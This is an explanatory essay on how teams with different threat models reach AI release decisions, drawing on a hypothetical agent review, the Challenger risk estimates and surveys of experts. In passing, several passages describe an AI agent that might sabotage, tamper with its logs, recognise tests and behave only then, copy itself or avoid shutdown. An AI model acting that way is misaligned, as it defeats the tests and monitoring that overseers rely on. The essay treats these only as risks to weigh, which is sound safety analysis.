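# How disagreement about threat models inside teams shapes safety decisions

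## What a threat model is and how people can disagree about one

A threat model is an account of what could cause serious harm, by what path, to whom, and how likely it is. Threat modeling comes from cybersecurity and national security, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). The Forum is an industry body for companies that build the most capable AI systems, and those companies now use the term routinely. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for catastrophic risk, uses it to mean "the specific ways that models might pose threats". Many people have a threat model that they have never written down.

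People who build or oversee a dangerous technology often agree that it is dangerous but disagree about the main danger. This matters because someone eventually has to make a safety decision, which is a choice, in response to a possible harm, to proceed, proceed with controls, delay or stop. A control is any measure meant to prevent, detect or limit a harm, such as a pause or a filter on what a system will answer. OpenAI made a safety decision in 2026. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company's own account, reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that existing pre-release tests had missed, so the company paused access and built new tests.

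### One agent, three reviewers

Imagine a company with an AI agent ready for release. A customer gives the agent a goal, and it writes and runs code for hours with little supervision. Three reviewers have to decide whether to approve the release, and the sales staff have already promised customers a release date. All three think the agent could do serious damage.

The misuse reviewer worries that a customer with ordinary programming skills might ask the agent to break into a power company's network. This reviewer wants classifiers (smaller models that screen requests and block dangerous ones), identity checks for sensitive uses, and rewards for outsiders who report jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its refusals). The test for this threat is to have people play attackers and measure how much further they get with the agent than without it.

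The misalignment reviewer worries that the agent itself might pursue goals, or use methods, that its developers did not intend. The agent need not be malicious. Anthropic's own misalignment threat model, written in February 2026, covers models that persistently pursue dangerous goals, but also models that make "more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations". A request filter gives little protection here, because the customer may have asked for something harmless. The reviewer wants narrow permissions, monitoring of what the agent does and human review of its code. To test the agent, the reviewer would use a long unattended run in which it has a real opportunity to cheat or commit sabotage.

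The theft reviewer worries that someone will copy the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model. A thief who has them can run the agent without the company's filters or monitoring. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) makes the related point that general access to weights lets people reverse a model's safety training. The agent's own behavior matters little in this threat model. The controls are tight limits on who can reach the servers and what software runs on them, and the test is to hire a team to attempt the theft.

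The trio is invented, but published work makes similar distinctions. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) treats sabotage by a model, misuse, and theft of weights as separate threats. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve companies' policies by the evaluation group METR, lists the security of weights and the safeguards on deployed models as separate components.

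A good result on one reviewer's test can be of almost no use to another reviewer. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models, but that an automated audit found slightly more misaligned behaviour than in an earlier model. These results would concern a reviewer focused on misalignment more than one focused on misuse. A control against one threat can also make another worse. *Misalignment or misuse?* argues that techniques for making an AI follow its operator's preferences also serve an operator with bad ones, although how much this matters depends on the technique and on who has access to the model.

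### Four disagreements that look like one

The three reviewers may disagree about what the main danger is, how likely it is, what counts as evidence for it, or how much risk is acceptable. People switch between these questions without noticing, partly because they express all four disagreements as "I don't think this is safe."

The choice of main danger comes first in practice. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) divide risk modelling into building scenarios, which means tracing causes from hazard to harm, and estimating the likelihood and severity of each path. Reviewers can be at odds over the scenarios before anyone has estimated anything. (Organisational researchers call a difference in how teammates define their shared problem a representational gap.)

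The choice of threat model can affect which abilities a safety test measures. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) recommends designing tests in a fixed order: identify the decision, then the threat model and a concrete scenario, then the abilities the scenario requires, then the level at which each ability becomes dangerous. In its worked example, a decision maker fears that software developers employed at a power plant or similar site will use AI to attack it from inside. The tests therefore leave out scouting the target from outside, since an insider already knows the place, and focus on moving unnoticed from machine to machine inside the network. The tests would have been different if the decision maker had feared outsiders.

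Whoever wins the argument about the main danger also decides which data the team collects. A reviewer who loses it may later have no data to support their concern. Company frameworks also assess some dangers more fully than others. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* estimates severity and probability for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack and loss of control, but describes the company's approach to harmful manipulation as still at an early stage.

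Disagreement about likelihood is simpler. Two reviewers can picture the same attack on the same power company, but one puts the chance at 1 in 100 and the other at 1 in 10,000.

Disagreement about what counts as evidence is harder to see from outside. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a Forecasting Research Institute experiment that illustrates it. In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical, for eight weeks of reading, discussion and forecasting. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so ignorance of those arguments does not explain the remaining gap. The worried group gave more weight to theoretical arguments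 with many steps. The sceptics mostly gave such arguments little weight, but would have changed their minds after real demonstrations of dangerous abilities. The groups also wanted different questions answered. The worried group cared most about progress in alignment research, and the sceptics about lethal technologies and AI systems visibly seeking power.

There were few participants, the institute chose them because they disagreed strongly, and none had a product to ship. Still, the first disagreement also appeared within each camp, whose members disagreed about which AI danger was most likely.

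Last, people can disagree about how much risk is acceptable. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) defines a risk threshold as an explicit limit on acceptable risk, usually a probability combined with an amount of harm. Two reviewers can agree on every estimate and still have different limits.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) estimated how common each kind is. They used language models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions about AI risk from guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, then identified the premises on which opposing guests disagreed. On existential risk, 40% of the root disagreements concerned causes (what leads to what), 26% concerned forecasts, 19% concerned current facts, and only 11% concerned what is desirable. The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both treat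 human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether the world could recover from a failure.

This is decent evidence that experts argue mostly about how the world works, but it transfers imperfectly to a release review. Podcast guests don't approve releases, and agreeing that extinction is unacceptable settles very little about how much risk of a smaller disaster a company may take to ship a product on time. Speakers also left 42.5% of their value judgements unstated, so the language models had to infer them. The share of disputes about acceptable risk may well be higher on a team facing a launch date.

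### What more data can settle

People can settle a disagreement about likelihood with data if they agree on how to interpret it. Suppose two reviewers both start out thinking there is a 20% chance the agent is misaligned. The company then runs 100 tests, and the agent behaves perfectly in all of them.

The first reviewer believes a misaligned agent would fail about 5% of tests, so its chance of passing all 100 is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If a well-aligned agent always passes, then after 100 passes this reviewer can use Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence) to lower the estimated chance that the agent is misaligned from 20% to about 0.15%. The second reviewer believes a misaligned agent this capable would recognise a test and behave. A clean record is then equally likely whether or not the agent is misaligned, so the estimate stays at 20%.

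The reviewers agreed completely at first, but the data led them to disagree. Another thousand tests of the same kind would only move the first reviewer's estimate closer to zero. A different sort of evidence might help, such as a study of whether the agent can tell a test from real use.

Economists have a general version of this. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) proved in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* that even vanishingly small uncertainty about how the evidence relates to the truth can leave people substantially apart after infinitely many observations. Under the classical theory, people who know that relationship will come to agree if they see enough evidence. Disagreement doesn't always persist under such uncertainty, and they work out conditions under which it does. So running more tests may not bring a divided team to agreement.

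People can agree about the evidence and still disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Suppose both reviewers put the chance of a serious incident in the first year at 1 in 200, but one would accept 1 in 100 and the other only 1 in 1,000. They would vote differently on the agent. More testing would help only if it moved their shared estimate below 1 in 1,000 or above 1 in 100, where they would vote the same way. Even then, their limits would still differ when they reviewed the next agent. Koçak and colleagues conclude that evidence can narrow disputes over forecasts and causes, but that disputes over values need negotiation or reframing.

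A company can raise its estimate of a risk without changing its decision, as Anthropic's public ratings show. In February 2026 it rated the overall risk from its models' misalignment "very low but not negligible". In April it called the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". By August, after a run of cybersecurity incidents, the rating for high-stakes settings was "low". Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that the company was still not slowing development broadly. That is consistent if "low" was always within the company's limit. An employee with a stricter limit could agree with the whole assessment and still want a different decision. Anthropic requires its risk reports to explain separately whether the benefits justify the risks, and leaves the final determination to the chief executive and a designated safety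 officer.

Gekker and colleagues want teams to agree in the design phase, before anyone has seen a result, on what level of ability counts as dangerous. This is sensible, though teams would mostly be having the same argument earlier and more calmly.

### What disagreement might lead to

If the three reviewers never agree, someone still has to combine their judgements into one decision, and the rule used can change the outcome. Three bad results seem likely from general reasoning.

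The reviewers may settle on a compromise control, a measure that people with different threat models can all accept. One example is a log of everything the agent does, which every reviewer can examine but which doesn't stop anyone by itself. Or they may fall into paralysis, where they don't decide in time and whatever was already happening continues. Trial customers, for instance, keep using the agent while the reviewers wait for one more test. Or commercial pressure, the pull of revenue, schedule or competition, may determine the outcome. The default is what happens if no one succeeds in changing the plan, which in this case is to ship on the promised date. A product manager who hears three incompatible warnings can easily conclude that the experts don't know, and ship. Paralysis and commercial pressure overlap when a launch is already under way.

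There is also a hopeful possibility, that disagreement produces a better decision because each reviewer catches a danger the other two would have missed.

The trouble with all four is that incentives could produce the same events without any help from disagreement. A company that badly needs the revenue may ship whatever its reviewers think. To give disagreement the credit or the blame, one would need comparisons like these:

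| Result | Would point to disagreement | Would point to incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Compromise control | Teams with one shared threat model, on the same budget and deadline, choose a more targeted control | Teams in full agreement choose the same weak control because it is cheap |
| Paralysis | Delay grows with the distance between threat models while the stakes stay the same | Delay lasts as long as someone gains from it, however much the reviewers agree |
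| Commercial pressure decides | Managers heed unanimous warnings and override split ones | Managers override unanimous warnings too |
| Better decision | The change of plan traces back to a danger that only one reviewer had raised | The team had more time or money, or less to lose by waiting |

Real cases seldom supply the comparison, so researchers look for evidence of what people sincerely believed. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) examined the personal home transactions of mid-level managers in the mortgage-securities business during 2004–2006. On average the managers neither timed the market nor showed caution, and some groups were buying aggressively. If they had seen trouble coming and sold mortgage securities anyway, as a purely incentive-based account of the 2008 financial crisis holds, they should have been careful with their own houses. Many of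 them seem to have believed in the boom. The equivalent evidence for the AI agent would be what managers and reviewers wrote privately before the launch, or what they did with their own shares.

Even that test can fail, because money can directly influence what people believe. In a column for VoxEU, the same economists discuss how rising prices may have encouraged wishful thinking and "collective wilful blindness". A product manager with a large bonus at stake may sincerely find the misuse reviewer unconvincing, and then it is hard to classify the dispute as either "disagreement" or "incentives".

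### The evidence and its weaknesses

Laboratory experiments come closest to separating the two. An experimenter can assign people to teams at random, give the members conflicting information and pay every team alike. But these experiments are less realistic, because the members are often strangers working for an afternoon on an invented problem, and nobody's career depends on the answer.

In field studies of teams, it is hard to tell cause from effect. If teams that argue more also perform worse, the arguing may have hurt the work, or a failing project may have caused the arguments.

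Accident investigations offer far more detail, often with internal documents and sworn testimony, but they cover only failures. If investigators found serious disagreement before nine out of ten accidents, that would mean little if it also preceded nine out of ten uneventful launches, which nobody investigates. Investigators also know which warning turned out to be right, which the people involved did not know at the time.

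For AI companies, much of the evidence comes from staff, former staff and the companies themselves, nearly all of whom have a stake. A company's description of its controls can also differ from what is running. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons were not applied in one setting for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. The public knows this because Anthropic disclosed it, which is to the company's credit but also shows how much outsiders depend on companies to disclose such failures.

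Critics have stakes as well, including Not For Private Gain (2026), a group campaigning over OpenAI's restructuring. It quotes court testimony from Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, that the committee twice formally requested a delay to a model. Those requests were safety decisions, but their number doesn't show whether the committee's members disagreed about anything.

Even honest participants can struggle to say whether a disagreement changed anyone's mind. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that when scientists who had run joint studies with their opponents were asked whether anyone's beliefs had shifted, about 41% of the answers amounted to "it's complicated". The motive for a decision can also remain unclear when everyone accepts the facts. After OpenAI broke up the team that assessed catastrophic risks, The Next Web's article *OpenAI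 split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* described the move as following a year of departures and reshuffles, but also offered a kinder reading, that a central risk team can become a place where warnings get filed and forgotten.

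## Why engineers, analysts and managers see different dangers

People with different jobs can sit in the same meeting, use the same words and be trying to solve different problems. Cronin and Weingart (2007) call this difference a representational gap in *Representational gaps, information processing, and conflict in functionally diverse teams*. In their account, everyone who takes on a task builds a mental map of the goal, the possible solutions, the actions that lead to them and what causes what. People draw these maps from their training and past work, so an engineer and a manager can come away from the same briefing with different ones.

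Suppose a company is reviewing an AI agent for release. During a trial the agent deleted a customer's test database, then restored it from a backup. An engineer, a risk analyst and a product manager all read the incident report. The engineer, who has spent a career tracing faults, sees behaviour that nobody can explain and is willing to delay the launch to understand how the agent fails. The analyst sees one bad event in 4,000 sessions and wants to know whether the rate is below the company's limit. The manager sees a fault that the backup fixed. Because customers have signed contracts, the manager treats the launch date as fixed and adjusts the amount of testing to meet it.

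The engineer asks for a month to find the cause, the analyst asks for 20,000 more sessions, and the manager suggests launching with backups switched on. Each proposal makes sense for one person's version of the problem and looks odd for the others'. The engineer wants to know why the fault occurs and the analyst wants to know how often, and finding one answer won't provide the other.

Engineers, analysts and managers probably won't notice that their different views of the danger are what divides them. Wudaru and Prencipe (2026), in *Bridging representational gaps through identification*, write that the gap usually stays hidden until people get frustrated, and then they blame each other's character or motives. The engineer decides the manager only cares about money, and the manager decides the engineer will never be satisfied. People who feel attacked listen less, which makes the original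 difference even harder to find. Cronin and Weingart (2019), in *Conflict across representational gaps*, trace such conflicts to assumptions that one side makes and the other doesn't. The conflict could teach both sides something if handled well, but they think it more often divides people.

Gaps in understanding tend to be worst among people who are new to each other, come from different fields, face an unfamiliar problem or are short of time. A release review for a new AI system can easily meet all four conditions. But much of the evidence comes from ordinary manufacturing and product development. Wudaru and Prencipe cite one study in which engineers, technicians and assemblers interpreted the same objects differently, and another of 40 product development teams in which conflicts of this kind affected the teams' success. Neither study looked at decisions to accept a small chance of catastrophe.

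### Two estimates for the same shuttle

After the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, the physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates and managers the lower ones. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

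The case for a figure near 1 in 100 was based on past failures. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, studied the record of solid-fuel rockets, the type NASA used for the shuttle's boosters. Out of nearly 2,900 flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Some of those were early flights of new designs, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature rocket. Careful selection and inspection of parts might bring the figure below 1 in 100, but he thought 1 in 1,000 was probably unattainable. Each shuttle flight used two boosters, which doubled the risk.

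NASA officials rejected the comparison because those rockets were unmanned. A 1985 NASA document said that because the shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". It added that crewed programmes relied on engineering judgement, while unmanned ones used numerical probabilities. Feynman couldn't tell whether the officials meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. They seem to have reasoned that the shuttle must be extremely safe because NASA only puts people on extremely safe vehicles, which would mean they treated a requirement as an estimate.

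The two sides couldn't reconcile their estimates because they disagreed about which facts counted. A hundred more failures of unmanned rockets would have raised an estimate based on Ullian's count but not the officials' figure. Both sides could have accepted evidence from shuttle flights, but there were too few of them. Before Challenger's last launch, NASA had flown the shuttle 24 times without losing one. The chance of 24 safe flights was about 79% (0.99²⁴) if the true risk was 1 in 100 per flight, and almost 100% if it was 1 in 100,000. The safe record was therefore only about 1.3 times as likely on management's figure as on the engineers', which made it very weak evidence for management's. It would have taken about 300 safe flights in a row to make a risk of 1 in 100 look implausible (0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%).

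Near misses could have settled the question sooner if people had agreed on what counted as one. On some flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints, once to a third of a ring's radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when it was cut to the depth of a full radius, so officials concluded that they had "a safety factor of three". They were comparing the erosion with the amount that would destroy a ring, while Feynman compared it with the design, which allowed no erosion. He gave the example of a bridge beam that cracks a third of the way through under the load its designers expected. The bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was never supposed to crack. Officials also had a formula for predicting erosion, but some of the data points behind it lay at twice the predicted value, so an error of that size would have been no surprise.

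Feynman offered two explanations for management's figure. Managers may have exaggerated to keep government money coming, or they may have believed it, which would mean an almost incredible failure to communicate with their own engineers. He didn't choose between them, and his evidence doesn't settle the question. If managers were exaggerating, they may have understood the risk already, so better communication might not have changed the figure.

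The engineers' estimates were much closer. NASA flew 135 shuttle missions before the programme ended in 2011 and lost the crews of two, or about 1 in 68.

### Are engineers the cautious ones?

Feynman's figures complicate the idea that engineers are cautious and managers are bold, though managers did overrule worried engineers at a meeting on the eve of Challenger's launch. He also collected estimates of the chance that the shuttle's main engines, which are separate from the boosters, would cause a mission to fail.

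| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

The independent engineer's estimate was at least 100 times Rocketdyne's, while Rocketdyne's was only ten times that of NASA's managers, so the engineers disagreed with each other more than Rocketdyne's engineers disagreed with the managers. Rocketdyne's engineers presumably knew the engines best, but they also had the most reason to think well of them.

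Feynman again based his own estimate on the record. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds and had failed seriously perhaps 16 times, 13 of them in the first half of that time. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. An engine fires for about 500 seconds per mission, so his guess works out to at least one surprise per 500 missions for each engine. The shuttle had three engines, but the crew could abort the mission with two working, so some failures would be survivable. Feynman therefore took 1 in 500 as the most optimistic defensible figure for the risk from unknown faults alone. Known faults that engineers hadn't fixed added to that risk.

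Even the definition of "failure" changed. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, counts a cracked turbine blade as a failure, but defenders of the shuttle engine counted only a blade that had broken right through. By that definition, no engine had ever failed, and cracks became a maintenance problem rather than a safety problem. Feynman conceded that this might be right, because cracks may always grow slowly enough for inspectors to catch them, but only three engines had run for long with cracked blades. An engineer who joined the programme after the change would have learned the new definition as part of the job.

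Feynman saw no gradual lowering of standards among the shuttle's software engineers, although managers had recently suggested cutting the tests. A separate group tested the engineers' code the way a hostile customer would, and everyone took any error found at that stage very seriously. The software engineers worked for the same agency as the booster engineers, so profession and employer can't fully explain how careful people are.

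Davis (1998), a philosopher who studies engineering ethics, looked at ordinary workplaces instead of accidents. In *Thinking Like an Engineer*, he reports how engineers and managers worked together in ten companies, which Byrne's (2000) review of the book places in and around Chicago. Communication between the two groups broke down in only some of the companies. Breakdown was predictable in companies driven by finance, and less so in those that put quality or customers first. If differences in training were enough to cause the trouble, it should have appeared about equally in all ten. What a company rewards seems to be at least part of the reason its engineers and managers fail to communicate. Still, ten companies from one region are a small sample, and people who answer questions about their own workplace may be tactful.

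### What surveys of AI experts show

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey emailed to 1,090 people with experience in machine learning or AI safety, which received 111 responses, mostly from academics. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Respondents rated their familiarity with four concepts from AI safety and four from machine learning. They also rated their agreement with nine statements about AI on a five-point scale, so the results describe attitudes rather than numerical estimates of risk.

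About 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The answers fell into two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a tool that people can control, and others saw it as an agent that may develop drives of its own. Safety researchers' agreement that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly averaged 1.29, against 2.71 for people in industry and 2.93 for academics. People in industry agreed most that catastrophic risks are overstated, averaging 3.57, and safety researchers agreed least, averaging 1.57.

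The people who build AI for a living were the least worried group on that question, whereas NASA's working engineers had been more worried than management. The AI result rests on fewer than 20 people from industry and about ten safety researchers, most of whom came through a single fellowship programme. The result is reason to doubt that engineers are cautious everywhere, but it does not establish the opposite.

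Field also found that many respondents barely knew the safety literature. For example, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things along the way, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well. Respondents who knew less about it were less worried on average, and Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement.

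The evidence for that is thin. The correlation between knowing the concept and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Cause could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. In a small experiment, Field's survey randomly gave each respondent one of four short readings, three of them warnings about technology and the fourth an ordinary news article for comparison. Opinions hardly moved whichever one people read, though a few minutes of reading is a small intervention. The safety researchers, in turn, knew less about some of the machine learning concepts.

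The Forecasting Research Institute's experiment was far more intensive, with eight weeks of reading and debate, but the worried and sceptical groups still ended far apart. Argument wasn't the only reason for the small movement in their estimates. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the full account of the experiment, that three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates credited the new attention that policymakers and the public were paying to AI risk. The typical sceptic had put in 80 hours and the typical worried participant 31, so Field's explanation hardly fits them. In about a third of the responses in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, scientists reported some change of belief after working with their opponents.

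Background probably mattered more. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting events across many subjects, while everyone in the worried group was a specialist. Both groups expected AI to outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 (the medians were 90% and 88%). But the sceptics tended to start by assuming that the world changes slowly, while the worried group tended to start from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The researchers looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would bring the two groups closer together. One of the best was whether testers would find that AI had abilities such as copying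 itself and avoiding shutdown. The answer would shrink a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2.

Reasoning from a track record made people pessimistic about the shuttle and seems to have made them relatively optimistic about AI. Rockets had failed more than a hundred times, so anyone who counted failures estimated a high risk. AI has never caused an existential catastrophe, so a forecaster who reasons from the record begins with an estimate near zero. Whether that is good judgement or a blind spot depends on how much the future will resemble the past, which the two groups disagreed about.

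People with very different risk estimates can still support the same decision if every estimate exceeds the level of risk they consider acceptable. Many of the sceptics found their own forecasts worryingly high. One argued that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both are far too high.

The analysis of podcast guests by Koçak and colleagues found a divide much like Field's. On existential risk, optimists mostly argued as if AI were an artefact whose makers can shape its behaviour, and pessimists as if it were a process that develops in ways people can't foresee. The study also suggests that people who appear to disagree are often talking about different things. When the researchers paired optimistic and pessimistic conclusions, 82% of the pairs about existential risk contradicted each other, compared with only 26% of those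 about AI's effect on human relationships. For instance, Eugenia Kuyda argued that conversational AI can reduce loneliness, while Andrew Huberman argued that real human company is preferable. Huberman didn't dispute the measured benefits but questioned whether comfort from an artificial partner is the good that people should be measuring. Guests also left about 40% of their definitions and a third of their causal claims unstated. Cronin and Weingart blame unstated assumptions of this sort for representational gaps.

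In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked researchers which areas of technical research on AI reliability and security should take priority. They invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas, and 53 did so. For each area, respondents said how far they agreed that solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. They also judged whether spending $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. All but one respondent rated at least one area highly on both measures.

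The researchers sensibly encouraged people to rate only areas they knew, but this left about five ratings per area, too few to treat the ranking as the field's agreed list of dangers. The top area, which concerns how new abilities emerge as models grow, got a perfect score for importance from three people. Tests for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons scored 4.67, also from three people, and tests of hacking ability scored 4.50 from four. A weapons specialist and a hacking specialist may never have rated the same area, so the survey can't show whether they would disagree about which matters more, a question they would have to settle on a release team.

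Surveys of a field don't measure disagreement within one team. A company hires from a small part of the field, and its staff then see the same internal data, influence each other and answer to the same bosses, so a divided field could contain many united teams. The effect of seniority may also differ between organizations. If senior Anthropic staff are more worried than junior staff, as has been claimed, that would reverse the pattern at NASA. To find out how divided a team is, someone would have to ask its members separately, before a decision, what they think could go wrong and what would change their minds.

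### Narrowing the gap

Common remedies include building a shared understanding of the task, pooling knowledge and making it safe to speak up. Wudaru and Prencipe point out that these rely on people already knowing where their disagreement comes from, and a team with a representational gap often doesn't. They argue that closing the gap takes both an understanding of how colleagues see the problem and enough trust, respect and liking to keep listening. The forecasting experiment showed that understanding alone isn't enough, and colleagues who like each other can still work for years with incompatible ideas of the task.

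Wudaru and Prencipe's main proposal is that people who identify strongly with their own professional group tend to defend its view, which widens the gap, while people who identify with particular colleagues are more likely to ask why someone sees the matter differently, and may draw others into the discussion. If they are right, a year of sharing an office with the product manager might help the engineer more than another workshop on the company's risk framework. The theory is plausible, but they offer no new data and write about teamwork in general. Their work therefore doesn't show that friendlier teams make safer decisions, and friends may also let each other's weak arguments pass.

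Cronin and Weingart want people to have relationships strong enough to survive continuing conflict, while keeping some of their different ways of thinking. Those differences are essential for safety work. If the engineer comes to see the deleted database exactly as the manager does, they will get along better, but nobody will look for the cause.

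## How warnings are worded, heard and held back

The person who first notices a danger often can't stop the work, so the warning has to reach someone who can. It may pass through several people, and any of them can misread it, soften it or decide not to repeat it. Misreading is more likely when people have different threat models, because listeners can fill in what a short warning leaves out if they already share the worry, but will probably fill it in wrongly if they don't.

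### What people hear in "unlikely"

Suppose the misalignment reviewer tells the product manager that the agent is "unlikely" to tamper with its own logs. The reviewer means a one-in-five chance, which is alarming for log tampering. The manager thinks the reviewer means it won't happen and moves on to the next item.

The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues have measured how much such readings vary. They used sentences from the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, which gives seven phrases fixed numerical meanings. One sentence in their study of 25 groups in 24 countries said it was "very likely" that heat waves and heavy rain would become more frequent. The panel uses that phrase for probabilities above 90%. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, only a small minority of readers put the probability that high, and the vast majority put it around 70%.

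Readers made the opposite error with small probabilities, taking them to be larger than the panel intended. So vague wording doesn't always weaken a warning and may even exaggerate the chance of a rare catastrophe. But it blurs the differences between small probabilities, and those differences are often the ones that matter in a safety decision. The panel's most extreme phrase, "exceptionally unlikely", covers 0 to 1%. It would fit both the NASA engineers' estimate of the chance of losing a shuttle (about 1 in 100) and the managers' (1 in 100,000).

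People also interpret the same word differently. One reader may always take "likely" to mean at least a 50% chance and another at least 75%, as the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* explains. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* notes that some of Budescu's participants ranked the phrases in the wrong order, and that showing people the official conversion table helped only slightly. In an American experiment, interpretations also varied with people's ideology and their views on climate change. This result is the most worrying for a divided team because it suggests that a manager who already doubts a danger may read a smaller probability into the same word than a reviewer who fears it.

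Official definitions don't match either. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares several of them. A 63% chance is "likely" under NATO's definition, which starts at 60%, but not under the IPCC's, which starts at 66%.

The choice of phrase can also change what people think about next. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* describes a test in which people complete sentences. After "It is unlikely there will be a flood, because", they usually give reasons why a flood won't come, such as less rain than last year. After "There is a chance of flood, because", they usually give reasons why one might. By saying "unlikely", the reviewer may have led the manager to think of reasons not to worry. "There's a 20% chance" would have been clearer and might have started a more useful conversation.

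Numbers help most when they are printed right next to the words. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested this on 924 people using US intelligence agencies' terms. Without numbers, readers' interpretations matched the official meaning 32% of the time. Printing the range in brackets after each phrase raised that to 66%. Putting the ranges in a pop-up or a table that readers had to click to open made little difference. Budescu (2016) also recommended letting IPCC authors give a narrower range when their data justify it, such as "likely (65%–75%)".

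These experiments mostly involved strangers reading single sentences. Colleagues can ask each other what they mean, but they will only do so if they suspect a misunderstanding.

### How a risk matrix can rank dangers wrongly

Many organisations turn such judgements into priorities with a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and damage on the other. People put each danger in a cell, which determines its rating. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that a matrix can rate the smaller of two risks higher even when people have estimated both correctly.

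Suppose a company rates a risk's yearly chance as low if it is below 10% and medium if it is 10–50%. It rates the damage as low if it is below $1 million and medium if it is $1–10 million. A risk rated medium on both gets medium priority, and a risk rated medium on one and low on the other gets low priority.

| Danger | Chance in a year | Damage | Priority | Average yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
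| A customer misuses the agent | 12% (medium) | $1.5 million (medium) | Medium | $180,000 |
| The agent destroys a customer's records | 9% (low) | $9 million (medium) | Low | $810,000 |

The average loss is the chance multiplied by the damage. The second danger's average loss is 4.5 times the first's, but it gets the lower priority because the matrix puts $1.5 million and $9 million in the same category and 9% and 12% in different ones. A company might reasonably give extra weight to very large losses, because one could ruin it and many small ones wouldn't, and the ranking would then look even worse.

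The errors are most serious when the rarer dangers are also the more damaging ones, which is common in safety work. In one of Cox's examples, probability and damage both run from 0 to 1, anything below 0.5 counts as low, and every danger's two scores total 0.75. A danger with a probability of 0.4 and damage of 0.35 has a risk of 0.14, but it gets the lowest rating because both scores are low. A danger with a probability of 0.1 and damage of 0.65 has a risk of only 0.065, but it gets a higher rating because its damage score is above 0.5. This matrix gives the higher rating to the smaller risk in every pair of dangers it rates differently, so the company would do better to choose at random.

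People with different threat models may also divide up the dangers differently before rating them. Say an engineer lists five separate ways for the agent to damage a customer's data, each with a 4% chance, and rates all five low. A colleague who treats "damage to data" as one danger would rate it medium, because the chance that at least one of the five happens is about 18% (1 − 0.96⁵, if they are independent). The engineer's chart is less alarming even though the engineer has studied the problem more closely.

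### Why people keep concerns to themselves

Some warnings never reach a meeting. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 full-time employees in fields such as consulting, finance and advertising. Of these, 34 (85%) remembered at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. Only about half said they generally felt comfortable raising concerns with the people above them.

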